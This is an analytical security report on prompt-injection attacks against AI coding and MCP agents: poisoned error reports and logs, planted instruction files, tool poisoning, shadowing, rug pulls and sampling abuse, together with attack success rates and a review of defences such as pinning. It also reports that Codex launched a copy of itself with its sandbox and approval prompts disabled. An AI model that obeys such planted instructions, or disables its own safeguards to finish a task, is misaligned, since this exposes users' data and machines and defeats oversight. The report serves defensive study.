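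Hyrax, which sells automated code review, recommends checking the changes an agent proposes before anyone merges them. This could catch malicious code that the agent adds to a project. But this review comes too late to stop Tenet's attack, which runs a program on the developer's machine before there is any change to review.

At the DEF CON security conference in August, Tenet showed an attack that worked even though a security product had detected the hostile request. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes a test with Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites. Cloudflare's firewall blocked the request and recorded it in a log. When an analyst asked an agent to review the event, the agent followed text from the blocked request in the log and changed the settings that direct visitors to the company's website. Tenet says this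 worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code.

### Who should fix it

Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June. By Tenet's account, Sentry acknowledged it the same day but declined to fix the underlying cause, calling it "technically not defensible". Sentry did add a filter that blocks one specific string from Tenet's tests. In mid-June, Tenet was still the only source for this reply. Such a filter stops copies of a known attack but not a differently worded report.

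According to Pinggy, Sentry says it can't tell malicious error text from legitimate text. That is reasonable, because software can fail while handling all sorts of text, so error messages can contain almost anything, including code and commands. GitHub's lockdown mode checks who wrote an issue, but a crash report from a visitor's browser has no author to check. Sentry instead looks to the companies that make the models and agents for a solution. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* adds that Sentry recommends middleware, software placed between other programs to check what passes between them.

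The argument is weaker for Sentry's MCP server than for the public reporting system. Sentry has to accept text from strangers, but it decides how to present that text to an agent. It could label sender-written text as untrusted, much as GitHub has begun to do, and the host could then require approval for any command that follows such text.

Tenet's August research also tested Seer, Sentry's own AI agent, which investigates errors and suggests fixes. Seer adopted a fix from a fake error report and passed it on as its own, and a coding agent that trusted Seer then ran the attacker's code. Because the advice came from Sentry's own product, it is harder to treat Sentry as only a carrier of other people's text, and a label on the original report would have helped only if Seer had kept it.

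Tenet argues that the attack can now be caught only "at the agent's runtime", when the agent is about to act. Tenet's own product works at that point, but the argument has merit. The host has access to both the stranger's report that the agent has just read and the unfamiliar program it is about to run, while neither Sentry nor the company's firewall has access to both. However, the host may not have enough information to tell whether the program is legitimate. Sternberg told TechSpective that distinguishing a normal package installation from a malicious one requires knowledge of the business, which Anthropic and the other model developers don't have.

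Sternberg therefore doesn't dispute Sentry's description, but he doesn't think it excuses anyone. He compares the situation to early cloud computing, when suppliers and customers took years to agree on who had to secure what. No such agreement exists for agents. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* makes the same point under the heading "Nobody wants to own the fix".

Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor's developer do not appear to have published replies to the June study. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic fixed a separate vulnerability Tenet had found in Claude Desktop that could have let an attacker send data to an outside server. That fix does not change how Claude Code handles error reports.

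### Whether attackers have used it

There is no well-documented case of a criminal using a fake Sentry report to take over a coding agent. CPO Magazine wrote in June that it was unclear whether anyone had exploited the weakness outside the tests. Tech Jacks Solutions reported active exploitation continuing until 21 June, but noted that the claim came from a single source. Tenet ran its own tests on real organisations' machines until 17 June, so someone writing secondhand could easily have mistaken them for attacks. But a company might not notice a real attack if its security software showed only a developer installing a package.

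The closest real case, in October, involved a planted instruction file rather than a fake error report. David (2026) reports in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that the company Forever Security found the file in a customer's Downloads folder. Coding agents look for such files because developers use them for standing instructions about a project. This one contained instructions to install a package already known to be malicious. Forever Security says it stopped the agent before any code ran, but could not work out how the file got there. In the company's own tests, similar files took over both Codex and Claude Code.

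The October file was on a customer's machine and named real malware, which suggests that someone outside a research team has tried to make a coding agent install malware. It doesn't confirm that attackers have adopted Tenet's method, because the file did not involve Sentry and the instruction did not arrive through an MCP server.

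## Agents led to change their own tool settings

Coding agents can usually edit files, including some that hold their own settings. The most sensitive of these is the MCP configuration file, which lists the servers a host should connect to. The entry for a server on the user's computer names a program, which the host starts under the user's account. Anyone who can edit the list can therefore choose a program for the host to run.

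Writing to the configuration file is more dangerous than an ordinary write because the host starts the programs listed there. An agent with no tool for running commands can still cause a program to run by adding an entry for it. The program doesn't have to be a real MCP server, because the host must start it before requesting its list of tools.

The configuration entry also outlasts the conversation in which the agent wrote it. Hosts reread their configuration when they restart, so the program can run in later sessions, when the user is working on something else and the planted text has left the model's context. The host starts the program without a tool call from the model, so no approval prompt for tool calls appears. The agent's only unintended action is the edit. Unless the host separately requests approval for new servers, the user can refuse only before that edit.

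### A chat message that reached Cursor's settings

In 2025, Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, showed that Cursor could be led to change its own tool settings. SC Media's *Cursor flaw risks RCE from prompt injections on MCP server, researchers say* describes an attack that began with untrusted text from an MCP server, such as one for the workplace chat service Slack. The flaw, CVE-2025-54135, has a severity score of 8.6 out of 10.

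The attack begins much like the support-ticket example. A developer has connected Cursor to a chat service, and someone else posts a message there containing planted instructions. Cursor's agent reads the message and creates an MCP configuration file in the developer's project. Cursor then starts the program named in the file.

NIST's *CVE-2025-54135 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports that before version 1.3.9, Cursor's agent could write files in the project folder without approval. Cursor did ask before the agent edited an existing dotfile (a file whose name begins with a dot, often used for settings), but not before the agent created a new one. A project that already had an MCP configuration file was therefore better protected than one without.

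A new configuration file can start a program just as an edited one can, so the rule makes sense only if the main worry is that an agent will spoil a developer's existing settings.

It is less clear whether the developer could have stopped this. According to SecurityWeek, Aim Labs said that Cursor saved the agent's suggested edits to disk and acted on them before the user accepted them, so rejecting the edit would have come too late. NSFOCUS's *Cursor Remote Code Execution Vulnerability (CVE-2025-54135)* adds that the program started immediately if the user had turned on "Auto-Run", a setting that lets the agent act without asking. A developer who had left Auto-Run off may have had another chance to stop the program.

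Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3.9, presumably by requiring approval for new settings files as well. The fix does not stop the agent from following a planted chat message. In an advisory quoted by SecurityWeek, Cursor treats prompt injection as a "separate" vulnerability that an attacker would have to combine with this one. This distinction is fair because Cursor can control which files its agent may write without permission.

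GCVE (2025), another public vulnerability database, listed no known exploitation when it published the record on 5 August 2025. Like the GitHub and Supabase cases, this was a demonstration by researchers.

### Approvals that cover later changes

Asking for approval before the first edit is not enough if the contents can change afterwards. CVELogic's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* describes a related flaw in Cursor 1.2.4 and earlier. Once a developer had approved an MCP server in a shared project, a colleague with write access could replace the program behind it, and Cursor would run the replacement without asking again. This attack needed no prompt injection, but an agent that could edit the server definition might have made the same change.

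Other coding agents have a broader version of this problem. The security company Mindgard reports in *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* that when a user approves a folder in Claude Code, Codex or Google's Gemini CLI, the approval covers every later change to any file in it, whoever makes the change. Mindgard reported this to the three vendors in February 2026, and all three closed the reports. Mindgard says the vendors confirmed that the behaviour is intended.

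The vendors have a practical reason for this design. Files in a software project change many times a day, and users prompted about every change would soon click "allow" out of habit. But few of those changes affect which programs the host starts, so the host could prompt users again for only those few changes.

Criminals already use project settings to run code. Google Cloud describes a folder, presented as a coding challenge, containing a settings file that could make a code editor download and run a program when someone opened the folder. An analyst at Mandiant, Google's security investigations business, confirmed that the file was malicious, and Google linked it to a known attacker. Security scanners had missed it for several days. The file was not an MCP configuration and did not need an agent to write it, so it is evidence that attackers are interested in settings files generally.

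### An instruction file in a customer's Downloads folder

In October 2026, Forever Security found a planted file named AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder. The file led to an MCP configuration, though it did not start with MCP. In Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet describe how they traced a blocked installation back to the file.

The instruction to install the malicious package came from this local file, not from an MCP tool result. The agent read the file when it started work in the folder, as its developers intended. The file also told the agent to register a new MCP server in its settings so that the attack would persist.

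The researchers did not write this file, but the evidence from the customer's machine is limited. The only source is Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents. It did not let the package run on that machine or learn where the file came from.

According to David, the file relied on a macOS feature, but the package belongs to a campaign that delivers malware to Windows computers, so it is unclear how much harm the package would have done if the installation had succeeded.

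The customer's file could have come from a website. Web pages can save a file to the Downloads folder without the user clicking, and Forever Security built a page to demonstrate this. The technology news site BleepingComputer tried the page in several browsers. David reports that Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file and showed only a notification, while Brave asked first. These results don't establish that the customer's file came from a website.

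The file does nothing until someone starts an agent in the Downloads folder. Weizman told BleepingComputer that people do this to tidy their downloads or to work on a file they just saved. Forever Security says about half its customers run coding agents there, but its customers are companies, so this doesn't mean half of all developers do. *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company counted more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions started in that folder.

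### What the two success rates measure

The researchers tested the attack on Codex by putting the customer's file in an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer whose programs cannot affect the real one. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) reports that when someone opened Codex in the folder and gave it any task, Codex first changed its own settings and then installed the package. Codex follows such a file only in a trusted folder, but Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there.

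Codex ran the program named in the file in more than 90 per cent of attempts. In most of these tests, the researchers used a harmless substitute that only opened a calculator, and ran the real package once. The rate therefore measures how often Codex ran outside code on the file's instructions. It is weaker evidence about known malware, because a model might recognise a notorious package and refuse to run it, and one run can't show how often it would refuse.

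The nine-in-ten rate also applies only after an agent has started work in a trusted folder containing the file, so it does not measure how often a hostile website could take over a visitor's computer.

Codex's sandbox did not prevent the installation, because Codex was able to start a copy of itself outside it. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) explains that the sandbox blocked network access, and that Codex then started the copy with the sandbox and approval prompts turned off. KIberblick quotes Forever Security as saying that the model itself wrote the option that did this, whereas David says the planted file told Codex to use it. If the model came up with the option, it removed a safeguard to complete the job, and a filter checking the file for such a request would have found nothing.

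Weizman and Samet wrote their own instruction file for Claude Code, which nobody has found on a customer's machine. It used a different setting, without registering an MCP server, to get Claude Code to send its requests to the researchers' server instead of to Anthropic. These requests included the login token that keeps the user signed in, and the researchers used it to access the account.

Claude Code changed its own tool settings in about half of the tests. *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* reports that it also ran code in about half, but KIberblick reports that it did so within the same session in only about a fifth. The two figures are compatible if the higher one includes later sessions, in which the researchers' server could answer in place of the model and send Claude Code commands to run.

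Claude Code normally asks the user to approve such a change, and Markovic reports that it often refuses changes that look wrong. KIberblick credits the approval prompt with stopping the attack in the other half of the tests. In some of those tests, the model may have refused the change itself, which would have protected even a user who approves everything. Without separate counts of model refusals and attacks stopped by the prompt, the test can't show how much the prompt contributed.

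The two rates are also a poor basis for ranking the products, because an unknown attacker wrote the Codex file, the researchers wrote the Claude Code one, and the files targeted different settings. The researchers did find Claude Code much harder to fool. They succeeded only with a different attack, so the 50 per cent rate applies only to that attack.

### Whether there is anything to patch

Forever Security argues that there is "nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch", because an agent that obeys an instruction file is working as designed. It compares the agent to a browser that displays a fraudulent website. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) found no public response from OpenAI or Anthropic as of 2 November.

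Both companies advise users to start agents in a project's own folder. KIberblick recommends the same and adds that a new folder inside Downloads is not a safe substitute, because Claude Code also reads instruction files in the folders above the one where it starts, so it could still read a file planted in Downloads.

OpenAI's argument about an earlier, similar attack doesn't apply to the Downloads case. Researchers at NVIDIA had shown that a malicious software library could plant an AGENTS.md file for Codex, and they recommended protecting these files and watching for unexpected changes. According to a summary on daily.dev, OpenAI concluded that the risk was not significantly greater than that of any compromised library. This is reasonable for NVIDIA's case, because a malicious library can already run code on the developer's machine. A website that saves a text file can run code there only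 if an agent follows the file.

Forever Security is right that neither product has a coding error, but its conclusion is too generous to the vendors. Cursor's agent was also following the editor's rules when it created a settings file without asking, and Cursor changed the rules. The makers of coding agents could likewise refuse to treat Downloads as a trusted project. They could also require the user's approval, outside the model's control, before an agent adds a program to its own configuration. Operating systems already prompt users before running a program from the internet. Users seldom add MCP servers, so they would see this prompt rarely and would probably read it.

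### How the attacks enter, persist and show themselves

The Cursor attack arrives in a message that the agent should treat as data. A model that could reliably tell tool output from its user's instructions would ignore the message. That ability would not protect Codex from a planted AGENTS.md, because developers design coding agents to follow such files. The agent would also need to determine who put the file there, which it can't do from the file's name and location.

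The changes also persist in different places. Cursor's new configuration file belongs to one project, so it can affect later work on that project, including a colleague's if the developer shares the file. Codex's settings apply to the whole computer, so every later Codex session starts the attacker's program, whichever project the user opens. The Claude Code change stays in the folder's settings, but a stolen login token works elsewhere until someone cancels it.

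A Cursor user might have noticed a new settings file among the agent's edits, an odd result of reading chat messages. But according to Aim Labs, the program could already have started by the time the user reviewed the edit. A Codex user had more chances to notice something, at least if the file came from a website. The browser would normally have shown a notification, the file would have been visible in the folder, and the agent would have changed its settings before installing anything. If an agent is doing the browsing, though, there may be nobody watching when a file arrives. Forever Security says about a quarter of its customers' agent sessions open a real browser.

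In later sessions, the clearest sign is an unfamiliar server in the configuration. The conversation may contain nothing suspicious because the program starts without any new planted text, so someone who investigates only that session could easily miss the cause.

Deleting the instruction file does not undo the settings it led the agent to change. The user has to remove the added server and restore any other altered settings, then replace login tokens that may have leaked. If the malicious package was installed, Forever Security advises treating the whole machine as compromised.

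## Tool descriptions that led agents to send data out

In tool poisoning, the server itself supplies the planted instruction, usually in the description that explains a tool to the model. This differs from the attacks on ticket systems, error reports and chat messages, in which an outsider planted the text and a legitimate server passed it on.

The term "tool poisoning" comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), published some weeks before the company's GitHub test. The researchers connected Cursor to a server with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions to read private files and pass their contents along with the numbers. When the user asked for a sum, the agent sent the user's login keys to the server.

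### Why a description matters even if the agent never calls the tool

The host adds every connected tool's description to the model's context, so a poisoned description is there from the user's first request, even if the task is unrelated to that tool.

The security company Trail of Bits calls this "line jumping", because the text reaches the model before the user has any tool call to refuse. The company's *Jumping the line* reports that the hosts and models it tested, including Claude Desktop, followed such a description while using other tools.

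A description can also change how the agent uses another server's tool, which gets around the isolation between servers. This is called shadowing. In another test, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server that sent email and a hostile one that offered the adding tool. The adding tool's description contained an instruction about the email tool. When the user asked the agent to email someone, the agent addressed the message to the attacker instead. The agent did not mention the new address anywhere in the conversation except in the arguments of the call.

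Shadowing is hard to notice because it alters a call the user asked for. A user who asks for an email expects the agent to use the email tool, so they can spot the problem only by checking the recipient's address.

### Why users seldom see the full text

Developers write tool descriptions for the model, and hosts usually show users a shorter version or only the tool's name. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven hosts in November 2025. Some, including the coding agent Cline, displayed descriptions on a settings page during setup, but users typically did not see the full text while the agent was working. Five of the seven also did not check descriptions automatically.

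The approval prompts in Claude Desktop and Cline included every argument of a tool call, but users had to scroll sideways to read the long ones.

Showing more text would help only users who can judge it. Trail of Bits points out that people often ask an assistant about subjects they don't know well, which makes them poor at spotting a small harmful change.

### Private messages sent through a trusted WhatsApp server

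A week after naming tool poisoning, Invariant Labs combined shadowing with a tool description that changed after approval. *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an agent in Cursor connected to two servers. The trusted server could read and send the user's WhatsApp messages. The researchers controlled the other, which offered a tool that returned a fact of the day.

The fact tool's description was harmless when the user approved it. When the server next started, it supplied a new description containing instructions about the WhatsApp server's sending tool, and Cursor did not ask the user to approve the change. The user later told the agent to send a WhatsApp message. The agent replaced the recipient with the attacker's number and added the user's earlier chats to the text. The trusted WhatsApp server then sent the message.

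The agent never called the hostile server, and the stolen messages did not pass through it. Sandboxing the server's code would not have helped, because the server supplied only text. WhatsApp's encryption didn't help either, because it protects messages in transit between devices and the agent reads them after they arrive.

The attack could take only what the agent had already read. Invariant Labs say they could extract the entire chat history "when in context", which means the agent must have listed the chats earlier in the session. They call this easy but give no success rate.

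Cursor asked the user to confirm the message. But its prompt showed a bare phone number, which means little to someone who relies on a contact list, and only a short greeting was visible without scrolling. The user had no chance to approve the new description but could have refused the message, so the NSA's summary of the case is not quite right that the data left "without user notice or approval". Under the current Model Context Protocol specification, hosts should show a tool's inputs before each call to prevent this kind of leak. Cursor nominally did so, but a user could catch the leak only by checking the number or scrolling.

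Many other applications would not give users even that chance. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined how 25 open-source host applications handle destructive tools and found that 16 had no approval step by default. Sending a message isn't destructive in that sense, but an application that deletes data without asking for approval is unlikely to ask before it sends a message.

### Tools redefined after approval

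A rug pull is a change to a tool's definition after the user has approved it. Invariant Labs compare this to an old problem with package registries, where an attacker publishes a harmless program and adds malicious code later. But the harmful part of a poisoned description may be ordinary English, which software that looks for malicious code is not designed to catch. If the server runs on its developer's computers, the change reaches users without their installing anything.

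MCP allows tools to change because honest developers constantly improve them. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents cope with changing servers, found that by the latest versions developers had modified 32.5 per cent of the original tools and retired another 22.1 per cent.

A server that declares support for change notices should send one when its tool list changes, but only subscribed hosts receive it, and they don't have to tell the user. The July 2026 revision also requires servers to state how long a host may reuse a saved copy of the list, which Model Context Protocol (2026) calls a "freshness hint". The hint affects how soon a new description reaches the host but has no effect on whether anyone reviews it.

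The user's approval therefore often covers whatever the server later offers under the same name, much as approving a folder in a coding agent covers later changes to its files. The NSA warns that an approved server can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without the user's consent. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, says current clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes.

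### Microsoft's warning about an invoice agent

On 30 June 2026, Microsoft (2026) described how a rug pull could affect a business. In its scenario, a finance team uses Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, to make an agent that handles suppliers' invoices. The agent connects to the company's list of approved suppliers, to Outlook, and to another company's MCP server, which checks bank details against an outside database. The person responsible for the service approves the server, but nobody does a separate security review.

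A developer then updates the third-party server. The tool's name and the summary shown to users stay the same, but the description now contains an instruction to collect recent unpaid invoices and send a summary of them with each check. If the company's settings don't require approval for changed descriptions, the new text takes effect at once.

An analyst later asks the agent a routine question about a supplier. The agent gathers the invoices, attaches the summary to its request and sends it to the third-party server. The server passes the summary to the attacker and returns a plausible answer, which is all the analyst sees.

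Each action looks authorised on its own. The company has approved the tool, the analyst has permission to read the invoices, and the request goes to a server on the company's list of permitted destinations. But the analyst did not ask for the invoices, and the bank check did not need them. This is another confused deputy problem, in which the server's developer uses the analyst's access through the agent.

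The invoice agent sends the data directly to the hostile server, so its requests to that server contain the evidence. The WhatsApp agent instead sent everything through the trusted server, so a record of calls to the hostile server would have been empty.

Microsoft gives little evidence that this has happened to a real company. It says that people have observed such techniques in 2026 "against a growing range of enterprise agents", but it gives no case numbers or investigation records and says it is not disclosing details of any affected organisation. Security companies normally withhold such details to protect clients, but without them readers can't tell whether the invoice scenario describes one incident, combines several or is only an illustration. The post is better evidence that the attack is possible with ordinary business settings than that it is common.

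### Which of Microsoft's checks fit the scenario

Microsoft recommends checks at four points, mostly using its own products. The first check controls which servers an agent may use. Microsoft advises companies to keep a list of approved publishers and servers, name an owner for every third-party server, and enable only the tools an agent needs. This would reduce the number of outsiders who can change an agent's instructions. These steps alone would not have stopped the invoice attack, because the server was already approved and the agent needed the poisoned tool.

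The second check is to inspect tool descriptions. Microsoft advises companies to review changes to them as strictly as changes to the agent's standing instructions, and to scan them for commands that don't belong in documentation. This check fits the scenario best because a reviewer would have seen the new instruction before it reached the agent.

The third is to control the action itself. Data loss prevention software can examine the arguments of a tool call and block sensitive content. It could have blocked the invoice summary. However, a tool that checks invoices has a legitimate reason to receive some financial data, so the software would need a precise rule about how much to allow. Microsoft also recommends human approval for high-impact actions, such as access to financial data. An analyst who had asked about one supplier might well have refused a request for thirty invoices.

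The fourth is to combine records from the agent and its servers and look for unusual behaviour. Microsoft suggests watching for new destinations, additional arguments and unfamiliar query patterns. An alert for new destinations would probably have missed the theft, because the agent contacted only an approved server, which then forwarded the data from its own computers. An alert for additional arguments would have been more likely to catch it.

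### How pinning works and what it costs

Several of the researchers recommend pinning, a more specific remedy. When a user approves a tool, the host saves a hash of its definition, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text. The host checks the hash whenever it receives the tool list and blocks a changed tool until the user approves it again. Invariant Labs proposed this in its first warning, and Willison wrote that rug pulls, unlike most prompt injection, "can at least be prevented" if hosts show descriptions and alert users to changes.

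Pinning would have detected the changed description in both the WhatsApp demonstration and Microsoft's scenario. But a fingerprint shows only that the text has changed, so the host should also save the old version and show the user what changed.

Few products do this. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) surveyed eight clients, developer kits and scanners in September 2026 to see whether they ask for approval again when an approved tool begins to accept new kinds of input. Six did not, and the survey could not determine what the other two, Claude Desktop and Cursor, do. The paper's practical test left the tool's description unchanged, so it doesn't directly measure rug pulls like the WhatsApp one. But the paper also found that Visual Studio Code ties approvals to a tool's name, so a new description would not affect them. Invariant Labs' own scanner used to pin descriptions,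 but later versions dropped the feature.

One reason is probably the number of legitimate changes. Ameur and colleagues examined 604 releases of 39 public servers, from January 2025 to September 2026. A host that pinned every definition in full would have requested 2,004 new approvals of existing tools, including 807 where only a description or title had changed. Users who saw so many prompts would soon approve them without reading them.

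This total exaggerates the burden on one person, since nobody is likely to use all 39 servers. Hosts could also group the prompts. The releases in the study amount to 565 updates, so listing all of an update's changes in one prompt would have required at most 565 prompts. A company can reduce the burden further by having one administrator review each update for everyone.

Ameur and colleagues propose a rule that triggers a prompt only when a tool's inputs widen, for example when a tool with a fixed destination begins to accept any web address. The rule would have triggered 645 prompts, but it ignores descriptions by design, so it would have allowed the changes in the WhatsApp and invoice cases without a prompt. The 807 prompts that look most wasteful are the ones that protect against tool poisoning.

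Pinning a tool's inputs as well as its description is still useful. The invoice agent attached its summary as an extra argument, so a host that allowed only the arguments in the approved definition would have blocked the request, unless the tool already had a field that could hold the text.

Companies could instead re-examine servers on a schedule, starting with those that change most often. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tested this on MCP's public registry, a catalogue of available servers. Rechecking the 5 per cent of servers that had changed most often found only about a fifth of later description changes among known servers, and it missed all new servers. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its fingerprint changes, with periodic checks of the whole catalogue. The study covers the short summaries in the registry, not the descriptions that agents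 read, so a company would have to apply the same method to the tool lists its own agents receive.

### What pinning cannot catch

Pinning protects whatever text the user first approved, even if that text was already hostile. *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes how the small company Workloft pins its own agents' tools. The company acknowledges that its system would record a server as good if it had been poisoned before the first check, so it also scans the wording of tool descriptions. In a test, the scan caught all 20 poisoned samples and raised no false alarms on 42 real tools. The test was small, and Workloft warns that a harmful instruction in plain language could still get through. Scanning is difficult because honest descriptions also contain instructions, such as advice to use a tool proactively.

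A server can also change its behavior without changing its description. The company that checks bank details could begin keeping or selling the data it legitimately receives, and every fingerprint would still match. Ameur and colleagues found that such a change defeated every rule they compared, including full pinning. If the server runs on the user's own computer, the user can also pin its version, which at least prevents unannounced updates. Users have no comparable control over a server on someone else's computers, so they have to rely on the supplier or send it less data.

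Pinning also does not cover the text that tools return. Two days after publishing the WhatsApp demonstration, Invariant Labs added a version with no hostile server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message containing planted instructions. When the agent listed the user's chats, it read the message and then leaked the user's contacts through the same sending tool. As in the GitHub case, no tool definition had changed, so pinning would not have detected the attack.

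The researchers found this version slightly harder and had to adapt their text. They suggest that models may give tool results less authority than tool descriptions, or that results are less prominent in the context, but they tested neither explanation. If models do give results less authority, training them to distrust results would leave descriptions easier to exploit, which makes pinning descriptions more valuable. Even with pinning, strangers could still use the WhatsApp server to put text in front of an agent that can read private chats and send messages. Protecting that user requires a limit on what the agent may send, or a confirmation prompt that clearly shows the recipient and the whole message.

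## Requests made by the server, and what the protocol leaves open

A hostile server can mislead an agent through its tool descriptions and results, which it sends only when the host requests them. MCP also has a feature called sampling, in which the server makes the request. It sends the host a prompt, and the host's model writes the answer.

With sampling, a server that offers a file-summarising tool can read a file and send its text to the host with a request for a summary. The host runs its own language model and returns the summary, which the server uses to finish the tool call. The server's developer therefore doesn't have to pay for a model or use a cruder method, and the extra run is billed to the user's account.

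The host normally decides what goes into the model's context, but in sampling the server writes the prompt. The server can present its text as a user's message and propose a system prompt, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. The host may change or ignore the proposed system prompt. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026) recommends that a person be able to edit or refuse each request, and see the answer before it goes to the server.

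### A file write acknowledged inside a summary

In late 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested what a hostile server could do with sampling. The researchers adapted a demonstration server from Anthropic to offer a code-summarising tool and add hidden instructions to its sampling requests. They connected it to a code editor with a "widely used coding copilot", an AI programming assistant. They did not name the product because others that support sampling could have the same weakness.

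The user asked for a summary of a source file. The assistant provided it, but also followed the server's added instruction and used a file-writing tool to save its response on the user's computer. It mentioned the new file only within the summary, where a user could easily miss it. Unit 42 says the user gave no explicit consent, but does not say whether the editor showed an approval prompt for the sampling request or the write.

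In another test, the server had the model write a short story along with the summary, at the user's expense. The editor condensed the tool's output before displaying it, so the story appeared only in the server's raw output. Unit 42 notes that this depended on the editor's design and that other hosts might show the whole response.

The file-writing test shows that a server's request can lead to an unintended action, but Unit 42 gives no success rate. The hostile server also supplied the file-writing tool, and a server on the user's computer could have written the same file without involving the model. The attack would be more serious if it used another server's tool, which Unit 42 considers possible but did not demonstrate.

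In a third test, the model's answer to the server contained an instruction that became part of the main conversation, and the assistant followed it in later replies. Sampling may not have been necessary for this, because a hostile server can also put an instruction into the conversation through an ordinary tool result. Sampling also lets the server write the model's prompt directly and use the model at the user's expense.

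### An experiment with and without MCP

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, argue that MCP's design makes injection more effective. They name three weaknesses:

- Servers declare their own capabilities, and nobody verifies them.
- A sampling request can reach the model in the same form as the user's words. In the three hosts they examined, Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue, nothing on screen told the two apart.
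- Text from one server can lead to calls to another.

Under the MCP specification, the client declares the sampling capability, so a host can leave sampling off whatever the server declares. The paper's first point rests partly on the mistaken claim that the server declares this capability.

To measure the effect of the design, the researchers ran 847 attack scenarios, most of them adapted from two existing benchmarks, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The models used tools through MCP servers in one condition and equivalent tools through direct function calls in the other. Both conditions used the same planted text and prompting strategy. The table gives the attack success rates.

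| Attack | Without MCP | With MCP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted text in data that a server offers for reading | 31.2% | 47.8% |
| Manipulated tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% |
| Sampling request | no equivalent | 67.2% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% |

Overall, the rate doubled. Maloyan and Namiot summarise the increase as 23 to 41 per cent, but the differences are in percentage points, and the smallest is 16.6, not 23. If the overall MCP rate includes sampling attacks, the two overall rates also cover different sets of attacks. Elsewhere, they put the increase at 7 to 15 points, in a comparison with results published for the original benchmarks.

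The paper also does not identify what caused the increase. The test's host must have presented something differently in the two conditions, because MCP could not have changed how the model responded if the text in its context had been identical. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) points out that MCP does not specify how much of a tool's description and output the model must see. Each host's developers decide that, so a result from one host may not hold for another.

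*Bridging AI and Software Security* (2025), an earlier comparison, found the opposite, with an attack success rate of 73.5 per cent for direct function calling and 62.59 per cent for MCP. It included attacks on conventional software as well as on the model, so its totals are not directly comparable with Maloyan and Namiot's. The disagreement is still a good reason not to treat either result as a general fact about the protocol.

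### Whether the protocol causes the problem

Remote MCP's *The "S" in Tool Calling stands for Security* argues that MCP amplifies existing weaknesses in tool calling and creates no new ones. It traces indirect prompt injection to research that Kai Greshake and colleagues published in February 2023, 21 months before Anthropic introduced MCP. The GitHub and Supabase attacks fit this view, since a developer could build an equally vulnerable agent without MCP.

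Adding servers, which MCP makes easy, can still increase the risk. In Maloyan and Namiot's tests, attacks succeeded 47.8 per cent of the time when the hostile server was the only one connected, and 78.3 per cent of the time when it was one of five.

The researchers also tested limits on moving data between servers, which are useful whatever caused the difference between MCP and function calls. With no limit, cross-server attacks succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time and the agent completed 94.2 per cent of its tasks. Asking the user before data moved from one server to another lowered the attack success rate to 31.7 per cent and task completion to 87.4 per cent. A complete ban lowered them to 8.7 per cent and 61.8 per cent. Asking the user looks like the better compromise for most work, although the researchers assumed that users would read the prompts carefully.

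Maloyan and Namiot propose adding such a check to the protocol, along with signed certificates for servers and labels on sampling requests. In their tests, this extension, AttestMCP, reduced the overall attack success rate from 52.8 to 12.4 per cent. However, the cross-server rate they report for AttestMCP is 8.7 per cent, the same as for the complete ban, even though AttestMCP only asks the user by default. The paper does not explain why the two rates match, so the extension may protect less, or interfere with more work, than the overall rate implies.

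Certificates would not have helped in the GitHub and Supabase cases, because a signature identifies the server that sent a message, and those servers were genuine. Maloyan and Namiot accept that injection through legitimately retrieved content "cannot be solved at the protocol layer".

### What the specification says about consent

Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), the overview of the November 2025 revision, makes a similar concession about consent. It lists principles such as user control over data and actions, but states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and leaves that work to the developers who implement the protocol. This is partly unavoidable, because a protocol defines the messages that programs exchange, and a server that receives a valid tool call has no way to check whether a person read it first.

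A host can also run every tool call without asking the user and still comply with the Model Context Protocol. According to the specification's overview, hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but the same document gives words such as "must" their binding meaning only in capital letters, and this one is in lower case. The specification's page about tools uses only a capitalised "SHOULD" for confirmation prompts.

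Mohiuddin goes further in an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the body that develops internet standards, and says that the specification has no binding security requirements. That claim is too strong, because the specification requires servers to validate a tool's inputs and implement proper access controls. But these requirements do little against a confused deputy, because its requests are valid.

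### Changes in July 2026 that affect what an agent can do

The protocol's 28 July 2026 revision deprecated sampling. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) advises developers not to add it to new software and says servers that need a model should contact a model provider directly. Sampling will keep working for at least a year. Model Context Protocol's proposal for the change gives low adoption and complexity as the main reasons, but also calls sampling the most security-sensitive of the features it retires.

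Removing sampling will stop servers from writing prompts for the host's model. Users will also lose the chance to review a server's prompts, because a server that contacts a provider directly doesn't have to show its prompts to the host. The server's answer will still enter the agent's context as a tool result, so a hostile server can plant instructions there.

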